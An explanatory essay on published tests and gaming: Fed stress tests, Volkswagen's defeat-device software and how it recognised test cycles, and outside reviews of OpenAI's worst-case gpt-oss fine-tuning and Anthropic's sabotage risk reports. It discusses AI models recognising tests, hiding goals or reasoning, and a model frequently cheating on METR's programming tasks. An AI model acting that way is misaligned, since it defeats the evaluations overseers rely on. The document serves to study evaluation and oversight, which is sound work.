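The worry that public models stop improving has a precedent. Before the financial crisis, a federal office ran a published stress test for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that the office never updated its mortgage model while the rule was in force, and that its scenario for house prices was too mild. As a result, the test greatly underestimated the companies' losses. This one case doesn't prove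 that publication caused the failure, but regulators have a good reason to delay changes they must defend in public.

The first argument for publishing the model is fairness. The Fed could require a bank to hold billions of dollars more capital based on a calculation the bank could not reproduce. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained of limited transparency, large swings from year to year and "the absence of any meaningful appeals process".

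The Fed's models also contain errors. Wells Fargo announced in 2025 that the Fed had lowered the bank's 2024 buffer from 3.8% to 3.7% after finding errors in its projections for corporate and mortgage loans. In the 2025 test, the banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.8 percentage points, less than in recent years. The Fed said this partly reflected unintended volatility in its models, according to RegReport's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025). Academics and investors can look for such faults only if they can see the equations. Aiken and colleagues expected outside comments to improve the models, but conceded that publication could delay updates and encourage a "model monoculture".

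Barr is probably right that publication will increase gaming, and the proposal acknowledged this. But the macro hedges are weak evidence for secrecy, because banks bought them while the models were still largely secret and needed to know only that the test would involve a deep recession. If the results were as predictable as Glasserman and Tangirala found, secrecy prevented less gaming than its defenders thought. Banks might well find it harder to game an unfamiliar scenario run through a public model than a familiar one run through a secret model.

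The Fed proposed to base the test on banks' holdings on 30 September and release the draft scenario around 15 October, so banks could not rearrange their loans after seeing it. This protection is only partial, because the Fed also proposed formulas to guide seven more of the scenario's domestic variables, which would make the next scenario easier to guess. People who write secret test questions for AI models must also decide what to reveal.

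Barr proposed resolving the conflict by no longer using the test to set capital. A fixed rule would instead set the buffers, at a level high enough to avoid an overall reduction. The Fed could then keep its models private and try unusual scenarios without causing sudden changes in requirements, and the banks' legal argument would no longer apply. But requirements would fit each bank less closely, so a bank with riskier loans might hold the same buffer as a safer one. Barr would let the Fed impose individual requirements in exceptional cases, which could revive some of the arguments about fairness.

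### The freeze and the final rule

In February 2026 the Fed decided to keep banks' capital buffers unchanged until 2027. Bowman said that waiting for public comments would let the Fed correct any deficiencies in the models before changing the buffers (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr dissented, arguing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026) that the freeze was the stagnation he had predicted.

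The Fed still ran the 2026 test, with largely unchanged models. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported in June that, in the test scenario, the 32 banks together lost $708 billion and their combined capital ratio fell 1.6 percentage points, from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%. All of them stayed above the required minimums. The fall was again smaller than in recent years, which the Fed attributed partly to stronger bank income.

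The freeze helped some banks and disadvantaged others. *DFAST 2026* found that 23 of the 30 banks with comparable earlier results had improved, and that 16 banks missed possible relief because their buffers could not fall. But First Citizens, whose ratio dropped from 11.2% to 6.7%, avoided a buffer increase. A frozen buffer is most misleading when a bank's risk has changed.

On 30 September 2026 the Fed adopted the reforms by six votes to one. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Fed will seek comments on models and scenarios annually and average the results over two years. Averaging makes requirements steadier but slower to respond. If a bank's projected fall in capital rises from two points to four, the first new buffer will reflect a fall of three.

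Barr complained that the proposal included no estimate of how much gaming would lower capital. The Fed could measure this effect by keeping a second model that it never publishes or uses to set requirements, and running it and the published model on the same data each year. If projected losses fell only in the published model, that would suggest banks were adapting to the test.

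## Volkswagen: a product that recognised its test

Volkswagen went further than a bank that arranges its holdings to suit a known model. It sold diesel cars whose software changed how the engine ran during emissions tests. The cars met the US limit on nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road.

### The published cycle

To sell a car in the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from EPA, and it does most of the testing itself. The car runs on rollers, and a driver follows a set pattern of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. The main pattern, FTP-75, imitates a city trip. It takes 31 minutes, covers 17.8 kilometres and never goes much above 90 kilometres an hour.

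EPA then repeated the tests on about 15% of vehicles, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group (ICCT, 2015). Makers also had to test cars already in use, and EPA tested a few dozen of those a year. Yacobucci (2015) reports in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that neither check pointed to a problem with Volkswagen.

Regulators published the test cycle so that every maker would face the same conditions and any competent laboratory could reproduce the result. Repeating the cycle will catch a maker that invents its figures or tests a specially prepared car. But Volkswagen's cars really were clean on the rollers, so a second laboratory running the same cycle could only get the same misleading answer. The EPA staff who repeated it were independent of Volkswagen, but they used the same method as the company.

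EPA had seen this problem before. *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program* (He and Jin, 2017) describes Cadillacs from the early 1990s that burned extra fuel whenever the heating or air conditioning was on. The laboratory test ran with both off, so it missed carbon monoxide emissions of up to three times the limit. EPA found out only because its researchers had borrowed a Cadillac to try out new driving cycles.

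In 1998, seven makers of diesel truck engines settled charges that they had switched off emission controls during normal highway driving. Leo Breton, an EPA engineer, had invented a portable instrument for measuring exhaust on the move, and staff had driven a couple of trucks around Virginia with it. Truck engines later had to meet limits on the road as well, but cars did not. EPA therefore had a suitable instrument for more than 15 years but no rule that required its use on cars.

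### Three diesel cars on the road

European researchers had found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the legal limit in normal driving. ICCT paid West Virginia University about $69,000 to find out whether cars built for the stricter US standard did better, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) drove three cars over five routes in California for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, but did not name the makes. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two that performed worst as Volkswagens, and Yacobucci identifies the third as a BMW. The Volkswagens had the same engine, but one trapped nitrogen oxides in a catalyst and the other broke them down with injected urea.

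Average nitrogen-oxide emissions, as multiples of the US limit, were:

| Test | Volkswagen with trap | Volkswagen with urea | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, FTP-75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | not tested |
| Highway, Los Angeles | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| City, San Diego | 34 | 16 | not tested |
| City, San Francisco | not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

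The Los Angeles city route gives the fairest comparison, because it closely follows the roads on which engineers originally based the laboratory cycle. The two Volkswagens emitted about 45 and 50 times as much per kilometre there as in the laboratory. The laboratory run even included a cold start, when the clean-up equipment hardly works, whereas the cars began every road trip warm.

Some of the gap had innocent causes, but their effects were far too small to explain a factor of 45. The portable instruments, gas bottles and two occupants added about 300 kilograms, traffic was slower than in the laboratory cycle, and on some trips the car was burning soot out of its filter, which raises emissions. Faulty instruments can't explain the gap either. When Thompson and colleagues ran the portable equipment alongside California's laboratory instruments on one Volkswagen, the nitrogen-oxide readings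 differed by less than 20%.

The BMW's result on the mountain road shows why one bad reading doesn't prove cheating. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody. They suggested that the Volkswagen with urea might have too small a catalyst, or that its maker was trying to save urea. They also took the good laboratory results as confirmation that both Volkswagens were "operating as intended", not knowing that the cars were designed to recognise the test.

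Thompson and colleagues tested only three cars and warned against drawing wider conclusions from them. Their results showed that a car could pass the official test and still pollute heavily, but not why.

### From a recall to an admission

Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem and said a voluntary recall would fix it. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), whose laboratory had tested the two Volkswagens for the road study, checked a repaired car in 2015. The car's emissions on the road had fallen somewhat but were still far too high.

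CARB staff then put the car back on the rollers and repeatedly drove the middle part of the standard cycle. Emissions climbed during the run, although the clean-up equipment was hot enough to work. The test changed the driving pattern but kept the other laboratory conditions the same, so Volkswagen could no longer blame hills, traffic or weather.

The regulators also had a strong bargaining position. They refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company could explain the results. He and Jin regard the power to withhold a certificate as one of the main reasons the US system works. The same power had forced the truck-engine makers to settle in 1998.

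Volkswagen admitted on 3 September 2015 that it had installed a "defeat device" (CARB letter to Volkswagen, 2015). This is the legal term for something that weakens emission controls in normal use without a permitted reason. Volkswagen disclosed that three generations of its cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests (DieselNet, *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, 2015).

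EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists about 590,000 affected cars in the US, including some Audis and Porsches. The software was reportedly in 11 million cars worldwide. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud and sentenced two of them to prison.

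### How the software ruled out a test

In *How They Did It* (2017), Contag, Li and colleagues worked out what the software did by studying the Bosch-made engine controller. They used software from Volkswagen's repair portal and technical documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online.

The software treated every drive as a test until something ruled that out. This default was safer for Volkswagen, which could lose its certificate if the software classified a test as ordinary driving. The opposite error only meant that the car polluted less for a while.

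The software recognised a test mainly by how far the car had travelled since it started. It stored upper and lower distance limits for a series of known test cycles. Suppose a test covers 3 kilometres in its first ten minutes, and the software accepts anything from 2.8 to 3.2. If the car has gone 5 kilometres by then, the software rules out that test. Once the car had strayed outside the limits for every stored cycle, the engine switched to its road settings.

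Software from 2005 had no such profiles. By 2009 there were seven, and some later versions had ten. They covered two test cycles that EPA had added for aggressive driving and air conditioning, which Volkswagen could match because EPA had published them. The air-conditioning cycle came out of the same research that had exposed the Cadillacs.

In December 2014, while CARB was already investigating, new software for some Passats began to check the steering wheel too. A driver on rollers doesn't need to steer, so turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for about a second helped the software rule out a test. With this extra check, the software could use much looser distance limits, and a single profile matched ten known test cycles.

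Once the software detected that the car was not being tested, it could change the fuel injection and the amount of exhaust fed back into the engine. Feeding back more exhaust cuts nitrogen oxides but makes more soot, which wears out the filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted 50,000 miles in normal use, less than the 120,000 the rules required.

Contag and colleagues also wrote a program to search for pairs of distance limits like these. It successfully analysed 924 pieces of Volkswagen-group software, taking less than two minutes each on average, and found a potential defeat device in 406. At least one profile was active in 333 of those 406.

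This is much cheaper than testing cars, but the program finds only the kind of device it was written to find. Contag and colleagues had to find another kind by hand, in the Fiat 500X. That car cleaned its catalyst less often once the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, and the European laboratory cycle lasted just under 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its cars could detect a test, and strictly speaking a timer doesn't detect one, because it only measures how long the engine has been running.

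### Testing off the published cycle

On 25 September 2015, EPA wrote to tell all carmakers that it would add checks for defeat devices to its own testing (The Auto Channel, *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*, 2015). It could now test a car under any conditions a driver might reasonably meet, and it declined to tell carmakers what the new tests would be. CARB announced similar changes.

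The new tests produced a result within weeks. CARB screened an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg with larger 3.0-litre engines, and on 2 November EPA accused Volkswagen of fitting a defeat device to those cars as well. They emitted up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen then conceded that all its 3.0-litre US diesels had contained one since 2009. CARB had chosen these cars because Volkswagen had already confessed to cheating with the smaller engine, so this success doesn't show how often the tests would catch a maker nobody suspects.

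Unannounced tests are also harder to defend in court. In 1997 CARB punched small holes in the fuel-vapour systems of some Toyotas and drove them around, and the cars' warning systems failed to detect the leaks. Toyota replied that the rule required the warning systems to work only in conditions found in the standard test. An administrative law judge recommended dismissing the recall order, and CARB had to rewrite the rule. A regulator that varies its tests needs a law that covers behaviour outside the published test, as the ban on defeat devices did in Volkswagen's case.

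US law already required carmakers to declare every device that alters the emission controls and to explain what it senses and why the car needs it (ICCT, 2016). Volkswagen did not declare its device. Disclosure rules don't stop a determined liar, but if a regulator finds an undeclared device, they make it a clear offence rather than a doubtful engineering choice. The European Union adopted a similar requirement in 2016.

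In Europe, the problem extended beyond Volkswagen. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real-world conditions. About 90% exceeded the emissions limit they had met in the laboratory, on average by a factor of more than six, according to the University of Michigan. Most of these makers didn't hide their devices but claimed that legal exemptions covered them, such as the one for protecting the engine.

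From 2017, new European models therefore had to pass a test on public roads, with portable instruments measuring their emissions. A European Commission working group was already preparing such a test before the scandal, as ICCT (2014) reported. At first, a car could emit up to 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, which was 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. Regulators later cut the multiple to 1.43 and then to 1.1.

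Environmental groups and several cities objected that the tolerance legalised pollution above the limit. Part of the tolerance was a concession to carmakers who needed time to redesign their cars, but part covered real uncertainty in the portable instruments. Both Volkswagens would have failed even the loosest version on every Californian route. Roadside sensors in European cities have since measured much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars approved under the road test than from earlier ones. The test also takes at least an hour and a half, so a 27-minute timer would not defeat it.

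A maker could still cheat by relaxing the emissions controls outside the road test's published limits on temperature, altitude and driving style. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method outsiders can use to look for suspicious changes in a car's settings without access to its code. It seems sensible to keep some tests unannounced, however the official test is designed.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

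An AI model that behaved differently under test could mislead an outside evaluator as Volkswagen's cars misled EPA, but the cause would be different. Engineers wrote Volkswagen's rule, named it and stored its settings in the controller, where Contag and colleagues could read them. Developers train AI models instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so a model might respond to signs of a test without anyone intending it, and there may be no line of code for an inspector to find. A list of declared devices would not reveal behaviour that the developer doesn't know about.

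Car regulators also had an easier way to check test results. The West Virginia team could measure exhaust in ordinary traffic because the limit was meant to control emissions from ordinary driving. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model would help with a biological attack can't wait for a real attack to check the test result. The evaluator can vary the test, as CARB did on its rollers, but the model may still recognise it as a test.

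## Two AI developers' worst-case claims and the outside reviews of them

An AI model is hard to measure even if it behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. A test shows only what the model did with the tools, instructions and time the testers gave it, and somebody else may get it to do more. The instruments on a Volkswagen's exhaust pipe, by contrast, recorded everything that came out.

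Two AI developers have published worst-case claims and let outsiders examine them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, retrained one of its models to be as dangerous as the company could make it, then measured how dangerous it had become. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that its models were very unlikely to sabotage anything important.

### Why a score is only a lower bound

If an AI model solves 30% of a set of hacking puzzles, it can solve at least 30%. A claim that the model is safe needs an upper limit on what anyone could get it to do. No score can establish that limit, because there may always be a better elicitation method that the testers did not try.

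The simplest method is to allow more attempts. If a model solves a puzzle with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If *p* is 2%, the chance of at least one success is 51% after 35 attempts and 87% after 100. Two honest testers could therefore report 2% and 87% for the same model and puzzle. The extra attempts help only someone who can tell which one worked. That is easy for a break-in and much harder for a laboratory plan.

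Testers can also have the model answer a question many times and take the most common answer. This removes random errors but not errors the model tends to repeat. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, collecting more answers makes the wrong one more likely to be chosen.

Further training can make a much bigger difference. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss model on long written questions about biological threats. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it scored above the experts' level of roughly 20%. Much of that gain came from removing the refusals, so much of the knowledge was presumably already in the released model. On another biology test, taking the most common of many answers did not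 improve the score.

Developers sometimes accidentally omit simple techniques that would improve a model's test results. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts, according to the change log of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought the risk that it had greatly underestimated the model's abilities was low.

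A reactor engineer can get a bound from 59 runs because each run is a random draw from known ranges. Elicitation methods aren't chosen that way, so if ten of them fail to raise a score, that is weak evidence that an eleventh invented next year would also fail. A developer that wants an upper bound has to try harder than any plausible attacker could, or find an argument that doesn't depend on scores alone. OpenAI took the first approach with gpt-oss.

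### OpenAI builds its own worst case

OpenAI's gpt-oss model is "open-weight", meaning anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run or retrain it on their own computers. OpenAI cannot take it back or see what people do with it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, but users can retrain a model to stop refusing.

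Wallace and colleagues imagined someone who wanted to misuse the model and had technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then acted as that person, using OpenAI's best methods of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. OpenAI did not release either version.

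This assumption was conservative in one way, since few criminals have OpenAI's training methods, but less so in others. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that other researchers had raised scores with more elaborate tools.

The acceptance limit was "High" capability, a level in OpenAI's own safety framework. In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged an older closed model, o3, to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so the study mainly compared gpt-oss with o3. It also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

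In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge that is hard to look up, and scored lower on OpenAI's other tests. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though part of its training was aimed at that. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran further tests with OpenAI. On average, the model did about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

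The training helped much less in cybersecurity. After practising on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, the model improved slightly on professional-level ones, by less than the margin of error. The study also tested models on five simulated computer networks in which an attacker has to chain many steps together, and none got through any of them without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, misuse of tools or abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking. Other elicitation methods added at most four percentage points.

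Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

OpenAI inferred that gpt-oss was below High because its worst version was generally weaker than o3, which was itself below High. It also inferred that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already download. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model had not reached High, and OpenAI released it.

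The second half is fairly convincing. The rival open-weight models did not get the special training, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to them. But as Wallace and colleagues warned, a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a big step.

The first half depends on whether OpenAI had judged o3 correctly. According to METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviewed the study's methods, o3 had scored above the expert level on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues added a new troubleshooting test on which o3 also fell short of the experts, but a large part of the case for safety still depended on this one kind of task.

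### What the reviewers saw and what OpenAI changed

METR and other outside reviewers received an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests. The results in the draft came from a different model, o4-mini, because OpenAI had not yet run the experiments on gpt-oss. The reviewers then questioned the researchers at a meeting. METR did not run the tests or consider whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss.

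OpenAI would consider only suggestions that improved the elicitation or added tests, and that it could carry out within 14 working days. The review was narrow and based on documents, but it came early enough to change the measurement. The NRC's advisers learned that the old codes left out the loss of conductivity after reactors had been running on those codes for years.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight as implemented and one as partly addressed. The most useful recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. It also added training on faulty protocols, so there was a proper attempt to raise scores on the test that mattered most. OpenAI adopted five of the seven suggestions on elicitation but only two of the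 six for additional tests, and told METR why it rejected the rest.

The one request that OpenAI did not fully meet was for clear criteria for calling a model High, such as which expert levels it would have to beat. OpenAI told METR that it made such decisions through a "holistic process". When METR asked again, the company said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. A regulator could therefore repeat OpenAI's experiment exactly and still not know what score should have stopped the release, whereas the 2,200°F limit for reactors is public.

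METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions. However, OpenAI considers drafts confidential, so METR edited a passage about these thresholds to remove a comparison between the published paper and the earlier draft.

It is unclear whether anyone outside OpenAI has repeated the full estimate. SecureBio repeated only part of it, by testing versions of the model that OpenAI had trained. A full repeat would require training new versions, which is possible because the original weights are public. However, this could cost millions of dollars, and some of OpenAI's training data are private. One repeat would also not be enough, because training methods and tools will improve while the weights stay the same. An estimate made in August 2025 may therefore understate what a misuser could do in 2027.

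### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

Anthropic's claim concerns sabotage risk, which the company defines as the risk that a model's autonomous actions will contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, the model might spoil safety research, poison the data used to train its successors, or distort decisions inside a government that relies on it.

Anthropic's pilot report (2025) described the risk as of early summer that year and dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4. A second report, in February 2026, covered Opus 4.6. Both concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. They went through eight or nine routes to catastrophe and explained why each was unlikely, using a few premises that applied to all of them.

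METR's verdicts on those premises come from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026):

| Report | Premise | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The model is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work | Agree |
| 2025 | It cannot reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Mostly agree |
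| 2025 | It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay stable from one conversation to the next | Mostly agree |
| 2026 | Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals | Agree |
| 2026 | Tests found no evidence of such goals | Agree |
| 2026 | The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain |
| 2026 | Its limited hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Agree, with significant issues |

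The 2025 argument began with the model's limited abilities. A model that cannot do long tasks reliably would make a poor saboteur whatever its goals, and testers can check this by giving it long tasks. By 2026 the model could do much more, and the argument began with its goals instead. Testers can only infer those from its behaviour, possibly in tests that the model recognises as tests.

When Anthropic published the second report, it said that ruling out a model's ability to automate entry-level AI research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

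That judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But METR pointed out that three had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. They may have misread the question or felt some pressure. METR did not think such a survey would reliably detect a new capability. It recommended tests that could put an upper bound on what the model can do, and believed such tests were still practical.

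METR's other main objection was that the tests of the model's goals might be too weak. METR listed misbehaviour that those tests had missed or that was hard to reconcile with their results, including frequent cheating on METR's own programming tasks.

METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but it isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model, so an outside review finished before the release would have had to rely more on the developer's argument.

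### What METR could not verify

For the 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, internal documents and written answers to questions. METR had to take some of this on trust, including Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used to build the new model compared with earlier ones, which it could not directly verify. It needed those estimates to judge whether the model might have made an unexpected leap. To check for misrepresentation, METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers. It had completed only one interview by publication and found no substantial inconsistencies.

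In one written answer, Anthropic said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model that loses rewards for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep the intentions but stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

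Both sides deserve credit for this disclosure, but METR learned of it only because it asked and the company looked again. In the 2026 review, Anthropic volunteered that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks. This left METR slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried about undiscovered faults in the other experiments.

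The reviews improved the reports. METR listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones in an earlier version of its 2025 review, but only three significant and nine minor ones in the final version, largely because Anthropic had made changes. METR was under a nondisclosure agreement, as it was with OpenAI. In 2026 Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review but did not.

### The risk reports of 2026

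In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing broader risk reports, which also cover biological and chemical weapons and the automation of research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing one every three to six months, under the version that took effect in July. Each report must describe the possible threats, the test evidence and the safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk.

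In a full outside review, the reviewer receives the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company. The reviewer can publish anything except confidential information, which in principle is clearly better than giving the company a veto over publication. But the chief executive and another company officer normally make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate, and they do not have to follow the reviewer's advice.

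A full review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic itself judges able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers.

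METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report that dealt with automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarizing the results. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. METR nevertheless agreed with the conclusion, because of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model could automate a key field of research. METR then updated its review to take account of changes Anthropic planned to make, but still found the support inadequate.

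The next report, in August, raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but had become less certain after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. At that point the trust had not asked for an outside review.

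The August report also corrected the February one. For 11 months, roughly 50,000 contractors had been able to use Anthropic's models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The February report had not covered the contractors' platforms. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its February rating of this risk from very low to low. An outsider who read the February report closely would have had little chance of spotting the omission, just as a reviewer of the invented tank's paperwork would not find the missing 20 tonnes.

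Anthropic also asked one of its own models, Mythos 5, to review the August draft, with access to the company's internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes and described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. Few outside reviewers have had that much access, but a developer's own model is far from independent.

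### A measurement and an argument

Reviewers have to check the two claims differently. OpenAI produced scores, so a second team with the same model and enough money could produce its own and compare them. If the scores differed, the team could look for the cause in the training data, the tools or the grading. Anthropic's argument covers much more of what people worry about, including goals that no single test can measure. But it has no final number for a second team to reproduce, so a reviewer can only judge whether the reasons support the conclusion.

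In its reviews of Anthropic, METR has tended to agree with the company's conclusion but find serious gaps in the argument for it. The blogger thezvi reported something similar in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* in October 2026. METR's agreement is somewhat reassuring because it had evidence of its own, such as its measurements of how long a task each model can complete. But the reviews have not yet shown what happens when an outside reviewer disagrees with the conclusion. METR has no power to stop a release and would have to rely on the company to take its advice.

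No regulator produced its own number in either case. The closest thing to a recalculation came in November 2026 and concerned the speed of AI progress inside Anthropic. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR spent about 11 weeks analysing the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that the company's models had improved as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025, so the pace had roughly doubled.

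Here the outside reviewer, METR, calculated a figure itself, much as the Fed runs its own models on banks' loan data. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

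### Do developers explain why high scores are safe?

Critics complain that developers report high scores on dangerous subjects and then declare the model safe without explaining how the scores support that conclusion. The research group Epoch AI looked at the biological tests in developers' reports and found that readers could clearly interpret only the automatically graded question sets, usually because they could see example questions. These sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For the other tests, the reports gave too little information to tell what a given performance meant.

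This criticism is mostly right about the gpt-oss study's limit but less fair about its reasoning. The study explains that a model can beat experts on written questions and still fail to find mistakes in protocols, which a novice in a laboratory would need help with. A reader can follow that reasoning and disagree with it. But the study does not explain how bad at protocols a model has to be to count as safe, or what OpenAI would have done if the retrained model had scored just above the experts.

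OpenAI replies that no single score decides the matter, because it also weighs likely attackers and available safeguards. The study was explicitly not a final judgement on risk. Anthropic's risk reports are a fuller answer. Their stated purpose is to go beyond capabilities and explain how threats, test results and safeguards fit together. Anthropic also argues that it cannot specify in advance exactly which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, because AI is developing too fast.

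This argument has some merit, since a test that is hard in January may be useless by June. But a developer that sets no firm limit beforehand can explain away almost any score afterwards. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web reports that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, while the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. By August, Anthropic was saying its models might give such attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

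Anthropic said the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about. That may well be true, but when a company relaxes a limit at about the time its products may be reaching the old one, outsiders will want more than the company's explanation. The Fed must seek public comment before materially changing its stress-test models, while Anthropic had no comparable duty for its own policy.

In its review of gpt-oss, METR suggested a compromise in which developers could update their thresholds regularly, as long as they gave the new ones to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. A reviewer could then confirm that a threshold had not changed after the scores came in, even if it was confidential.

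## Re-testing AI models from outside and from inside the developer

METR judged OpenAI's and Anthropic's estimates mainly by reading documents and questioning staff. Two government bodies, one American and one British, run the models themselves, much as EPA's laboratory repeated carmakers' exhaust tests.

### The American and British testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026, so all five leading US developers now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The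 government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its published tests use the older name.

Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), dates from 2023. A former US official wrote in Just Security that it is widely considered the most capable government body of its kind.

Both bodies test some models before release, and developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Refusals can otherwise hide what a model can do, as they did with gpt-oss. The safeguards include both filters that the developer runs around the model and refusals trained into the model itself. In tests it published in July 2026, CAISI had the filters switched off for the US models but left the trained refusals in place for every model. Someone who trained the refusals away might therefore find a model more capable than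 CAISI did.

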